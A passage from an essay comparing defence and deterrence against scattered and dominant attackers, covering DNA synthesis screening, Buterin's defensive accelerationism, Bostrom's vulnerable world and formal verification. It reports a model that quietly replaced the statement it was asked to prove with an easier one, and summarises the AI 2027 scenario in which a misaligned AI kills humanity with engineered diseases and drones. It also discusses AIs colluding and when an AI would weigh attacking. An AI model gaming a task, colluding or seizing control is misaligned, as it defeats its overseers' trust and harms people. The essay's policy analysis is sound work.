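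The policy may still reach beyond federal grantees, because a supplier might find it simpler to screen every customer than to separate grantees from the rest. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

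*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those would catch a particular order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. This would cut access less than fourfold, whereas Esvelt's hundredfold reduction requires suppliers to stop at least 99% of such orders.

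### How each strategy helps the other

Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through. As with hidden car trackers, this works best when running into the defence has serious consequences for the attacker. If suppliers report dangerous orders and police investigate them, the same buyer has a 72% chance of being investigated. That risk could deter an extremist who fears prison but not a zealot, although the police might arrest the zealot before he could attack.

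The two strategies also suit different opponents. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue in Paxton's collection that limiting capabilities is the best way to stop terrorists, whereas states have the resources to get around such limits and so need to expect consequences. As the ability to make weapons spreads, it becomes harder to tell a state's attack from a terrorist's. If only a few governments can make a weapon, each is an obvious suspect after an attack, but if thousands of individuals can make one too, a government that attacks can more plausibly blame one of them.

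Restricting access therefore makes attribution easier. If a genetic clue is as distinctive as the coding habit in the earlier example and there are 30,000 equally likely suspects, a person who fits the clue has only a 3% chance of being guilty. If screening had reduced the number of people with access to 300, the chance would be about 77%.

Good defences also give investigators time. A government whose hospitals and power stations are still working is under less pressure to strike back before it knows who was responsible. Esvelt opposes a standing promise to retaliate, because somebody could stage an attack to set two countries against each other.

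## Defensive accelerationism as a bet on denial

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Buterin set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress driven by markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential". The last refers to differential technology development, an older idea from the effective altruism movement, which means promoting technologies that favour defence and discouraging those that favour attack.

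The programme includes air filters, vaccines, secure software, tools for spotting scams, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. One of Buterin's models is Switzerland. Its mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it survive while its cantons kept a lot of power. He argues that people need a powerful protector less when defence is easy.

### How far the bet goes

In two sentences of the 2023 essay, Buterin comes close to stating a preference for denial over punishment. He writes that a more secure internet would reduce the need to violate people's privacy to "go after each individual hacker", and that faster vaccines would reduce the need to pursue people for spreading disease. He admits that this does not work everywhere, since nobody wants to wear body armour all the time. He claims that society can rely less on finding attackers, which could be true even if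 they keep attacking.

Critics concerned with AI safety replied that these defences might take decades to build, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. In his 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his programme and added two measures to delay the danger. One was legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. The other was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if liability proved too weak.

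The computing cut would work through a chip in each industrial AI machine. The chip would let the machine run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an authorisation every week. One set of signatures would cover every machine, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

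Liability is a threat of punishment, so defensive accelerationism does not rely only on denial. The computing cut is denial, because it removes something a dangerous project needs, but it is highly centralized. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI hardware by refusing to sign. That would be useful in an emergency, but it would also let a captured or corrupt body extort everyone else. The scheme deliberately exempts consumer devices, so it would not stop people who can cause harm with a laptop. Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", because he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer does today in about five years.

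Buterin never sets out his argument formally, but it seems to rest on five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities will spread to many people.
2. Punishing that many attackers would take mass surveillance and concentrated power.
3. Good enough defences can be ready in time.
4. People can deploy them without central control.
5. A well-defended world needs few threats of punishment.

### Will dangerous capabilities spread?

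Buterin has good reasons to expect them to. In 2023 anyone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the result within five days. California's proposed AI law of 2024 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had trained a top-quality model for about $6 million. Buterin concludes that only a world government could "detect and stop every small group" working on its own processors.

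The main objection is that the most dangerous capabilities may become concentrated instead. That happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which one American and one Chinese project pull far ahead of everyone else. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), an annotated copy of Buterin's reply, Kokotajlo says he imagines the leading companies absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The main danger would then be one extremely powerful attacker, and a programme designed to stop thousands of weak ones might work badly against it. Dangerous capabilities can also stay rare for a long time, as nuclear weapons have for eighty years.

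Buterin answers that concentration is a choice, and a bad one. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that defence becomes unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore wants capable AI to be widely available, though he does not think being open source is enough reason to speed up the most advanced systems. Kokotajlo agrees that if this argument is right, hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier.

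But d/acc needs the same diffusion that it is meant to protect people from. A freely available model that helps a small town check its own software also helps a stranger look for flaws in that software. Diffusion therefore helps defence only if defenders can use new tools about as quickly as attackers can.

### Does punishing many attackers require a surveillance state?

Buterin's case for this premise starts with the limits on past rulers. Even a brutal empire could not pay attention to everyone, so its opponents usually had somewhere to regroup. AI could remove that limit. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar technology would let 500 people control a country.

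He also doubts that communities can punish people fairly without central control. His evidence is from Gitcoin Grants, where small donations help decide how a larger fund is shared among projects. After a dispute over payments to social media influencers, he proposed letting people spend $1 to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated it. Buterin concludes that people find it much harder to respond collectively to harm than to reward good work, and cites mob justice as an example of what can go wrong. One unpopular funding rule is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the claim fits the common practice of leaving punishment to courts.

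Kokotajlo objects that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would prefer "armoring the sheep" to hunting wolves if both were possible, but thinks the choice has to be judged case by case.

Murder is a good counterexample to the idea that punishment always needs mass surveillance. The comparison is weaker when there are more attackers than police can investigate, or when a single murderer could kill a million people. Even then, police can concentrate on a few offenders at a time or pressure the companies that attackers use. So the idea seems too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing for attacks that are both easy to carry out and too destructive to allow even once.

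Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is about that kind of attack, holds that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually reach a level at which devastation is extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *civilizational vulnerabilities*, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. The present order is vulnerable because policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely.

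Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In a passage of *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quoted by the economics blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines that a government might ban all research in nuclear physics or try to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electrical current. If it failed, civil wars fought with nuclear weapons might end only when nobody could put together another bomb. Bostrom thinks stabilising such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, though he does not mainly argue that the hypothesis is true.

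Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to intercept an attack before it happens. Unlike deterrence by punishment, it could stop even someone who doesn't fear prison. Bostrom and Buterin therefore both want to make attacks fail, but they disagree about whether to do this by controlling potential attackers or by protecting potential victims.

In one scenario from Bostrom's paper, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin replies in *d/acc* that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was very slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. In his 2025 response to *AI 2027*, he adds that a powerful AI could take over a system of central control and use it to attack.

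This is a good reason to fear a world police force, but the world may still need one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will invent a technology that only such a force could contain. The force would prevent 90% of the resulting disasters but would have a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Creating it would lower the risk of devastation by 9 percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by 20. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the force is worth creating only if the chance of such a technology is above about 22%. Nobody knows either probability, and much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Buterin probably comes from different guesses about them.

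Surveillance would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, since even a force that stopped 999 nuclear attacks in every 1,000 would let one through.

The physicist Michael Nielsen raises a third possibility in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem, because the only sensible way to govern such a recipe may be never to discover it.

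Buterin doubts that knowledge can be held back for long. He grants that restraint has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but thinks that without a totalitarian government, whoever cheats most will eventually get ahead. His argument is plausible for technologies with large military or commercial benefits, but weaker for narrow experiments with few benefits, such as those Esvelt wants to ban because they would identify viruses that could cause a pandemic.

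### Can defences be ready in time?

In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI with goals its developers did not intend takes control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the attacker in this scenario gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

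He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of about 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to one or fewer, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the claim is right only near the top of his range. The calculation also assumes that the three measures work independently.

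Kokotajlo accepts that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the scenario and that a rival, trustworthy AI could prepare defences against any particular plan, but he doubts such a rival would exist. He thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI. An attacker that controlled every advanced AI could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

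Others in the discussion were divided. The researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag might not matter much, because both defences and an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He also suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate against humanity, in which case having more of them would not help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

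Most of these objections depend on there being a single dominant attacker that also controls the tools for defence. They are much weaker when the attackers are thousands of people using ordinary equipment, because governments and companies will usually have AI at least as good as the attackers'. Yudkowsky's complaint applies to both cases, since defenders often fail to act until after the first disaster, even when they have the means.

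Another objection is that choosing defensive technologies may achieve little, because attackers and defenders both adopt new technologies and adapt to each other, so the balance between them rarely changes. But this would also make the spread of dangerous capabilities less frightening, which challenges d/acc's critics as much as d/acc itself. There are also clear exceptions. Hydrogen bombs made it useless to stop nine bombers in ten, and a patch can end a whole class of attack overnight. Even where the balance looks stable, that may be only because defenders kept spending to maintain it.

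Nielsen questions whether anyone can tell which technologies are defensive. Many governments have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a country can cause deaths by withholding a vaccine. Buterin concedes that the boundary is blurred and that a technology may help different sides at different times. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

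### Proving that software is secure

Buterin's optimism has its firmest basis in software. In *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin (2026) rejects the idea that powerful AI will force the internet to depend on large organisations and a worldwide hunt for attackers. He expects a difficult transition to a world that favours defenders more than today's does.

Formal verification starts with an exact statement of what a program must do. For the messaging service Signal, one such statement is that an eavesdropper cannot tell the key protecting a conversation from a random one without also solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. Somebody then writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. A user who wants to trust the program then has to read only the proven statement instead of all the code.

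The method is decades old but still little used, largely because the proofs are so tedious to write. AI is changing that. According to a presentation by the developers of Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified an important safety check in Move, a language for programs that handle cryptocurrency. The work was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. Anthropic's Claude did much of the routine work, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

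AI could also make secure programs run faster. Programmers usually write in languages that people can read easily, which makes the programs somewhat slower. Buterin suggests that an AI write a second version in very low-level code and prove that it always behaves like the readable one. Since a computer checks the proof, nobody needs to supervise the AI while it works, but a person still needs to check what it proved. Buterin reports that one model he used replaced the statement he had given it with an easier one.

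A valid proof can also miss the flaw that matters. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert, a formally verified compiler, could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the space reserved for it. The people who verified it had assumed another program would catch the mistake. In other cases only part of the code had a proof, and the serious bugs were in the rest. Attackers can recover a secret key by measuring a device's electrical signals, which a proof about the software does not cover.

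Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company that had said no bugs had been found in its verified code. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The two firms were in a bitter public dispute at the time, but Buterin also cites failures in Cryspen's software as examples of the limits of formal verification.

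Buterin accepts that no proof can show that a program does what people want, because nobody can write down everything they want. Verification compares several descriptions of the same intention, such as a fast program, a readable one and a list of properties, and reveals where they disagree. Ten versions of a program could all match and still share a fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

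He proposes protecting a small "secure core" and accepting that other software will have bugs. The core might include part of the operating system, the hardware and Ethereum itself, while everything else runs with as few permissions as possible. This seems achievable, and it would hold against any number of attackers who rely on flaws in the core. It would not stop attackers who deceive people, since those people have permission to open the files.

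The transition may also be long. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, argues that the cost of finding and exploiting bugs is falling exponentially and that most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. The firm sells security services, but its warning is consistent with how slowly organisations install patches. Even if developers can prove new software secure within a few years, hospitals and factories may still be using old software a decade later.

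### Can defences spread without central control?

Some of them clearly can. Buterin's essays describe Balvi, a fund set up with a windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021. It has paid for research on germicidal light, air-quality monitoring and vaccines, and it requires its projects to be open source so that anyone can copy the results without asking permission. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that disappears within two months because filtered air has already slowed the disease, even though only about 60% of people follow the basic precautions.

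How much voluntary adoption can achieve depends heavily on how contagious the disease is. Suppose the measures cut transmission 18-fold wherever people have installed them and have no effect elsewhere. If each case would normally infect three others, the measures can stop the disease once they cover about 71% of the places where people would have caught it. If each case would infect 12 others, they have to cover just over 97%. A country might reach 71% through persuasion and low prices, but it would probably need rules for buildings to reach 97%.

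Buterin could reply that a building standard is a mild form of central control because it applies to everyone, requires no information about individuals and gives officials little discretion to abuse. This answer is reasonable and fits his support for liability, but it means that d/acc depends on governments more than the word "decentralized" suggests.

Another difficulty is that people tend to underfund defences that protect everyone. Nielsen says d/acc leaves open how to make safety more profitable. He notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models".

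Buterin has proposed a method called deep funding for dividing money among projects. People give poor answers when asked what a project is worth to humanity. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding instead asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jury have the most influence. This may be a good way to divide a fund fairly, but somebody still has to provide the money. Buterin's examples come mostly from cryptocurrency communities, and cleaner air in every school would probably cost far more than they could pay.

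Nielsen also doubts that open-source tools spread power. Anyone may change the code of an open-source browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so most accept what its developers give them. AI that writes software on request might give people back some control over their software, but he expects this to be only partial because saying exactly what you want is a difficult skill, and formal verification has the same problem.

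### Do good defences make threats unnecessary?

Buterin's clearest argument that denial deters is in the July 2025 essay. He writes that a high probability of an attack "even partially failing" would strongly discourage an AI that already had a powerful position. Suppose its present position is worth 90 to the AI, complete control would be worth 100, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. It would attack only if its chance of success were above 90%, so a defence with a 15% chance of stopping it would be enough to deter it.

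But the AI ends up with nothing only if somebody punishes it after the attack fails. If it could fail and keep its position, an attack with an 85% chance of success would be worth 98.5 on average, and the AI would attack. In this example, a weak defence deters the AI because a failed attack would be severely punished.

Scattered attackers are harder to deter with defences alone, because many have little to lose and any chance of success makes a free attempt worthwhile. Even if a defence stops all but one in a million attempts, 10,000 people who each make 100 free attempts a year will succeed once a year on average. This is tolerable if a success means one stolen bank account, but not if it means a pandemic.

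Strong defences make small threats of punishment more effective. If an attacker values success at 100 and has a one in a million chance of it, each attempt is worth only 0.0001 on average. With a penalty of 200, a one in two million chance of punishment per attempt cancels that gain. In principle, the police could deter a million such attempts a year if they were able to catch one person every two years. If the chance of success were 50%, each attempt would have to carry a 25% chance of the same penalty.

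Real people do not respond to odds of one in two million, and somebody who attacks for fame or overestimates their own skill may ignore them. Still, the calculation supports a weaker version of the premise, that better defences reduce the amount of punishment a society needs but rarely eliminate the need for it. This version is enough for Buterin's purposes, since a police force that has to solve only a few cases a year doesn't need to watch everybody.

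### What each side would have to show

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, running to about 2035. He would have to explain which defences people start building now, who builds the rest, and why an untrustworthy AI that had already won over political and business leaders could not stop them. Supporters of d/acc could answer a similar challenge about scattered attackers by estimating, for each serious danger, when ordinary people will be able to cause it, when a defence will be ready, and how much of the population it will cover by then. Defences for software and air quality look fairly promising on this test. If there were a recipe for an easily made nuclear bomb, defence against it would fail the test, since no affordable system could protect every city.

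Supporters of preventive policing would need to show that such a technology is likely enough to justify the risk of tyranny, that surveillance could catch almost everyone who tried to use it, and that the people running the surveillance would be accountable. Those who prefer ignorance would need a way to recognise a dangerous line of research before anyone completes it, and to persuade every capable country to stop.

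The dispute over concentration depends on partly measurable factors, such as how far the leading AI developer is ahead of its rivals and how long freely available models take to catch up. A short gap would help independent defenders and undermine Kokotajlo's main objection, but it would also leave less time to install defences before attackers have the same tools.
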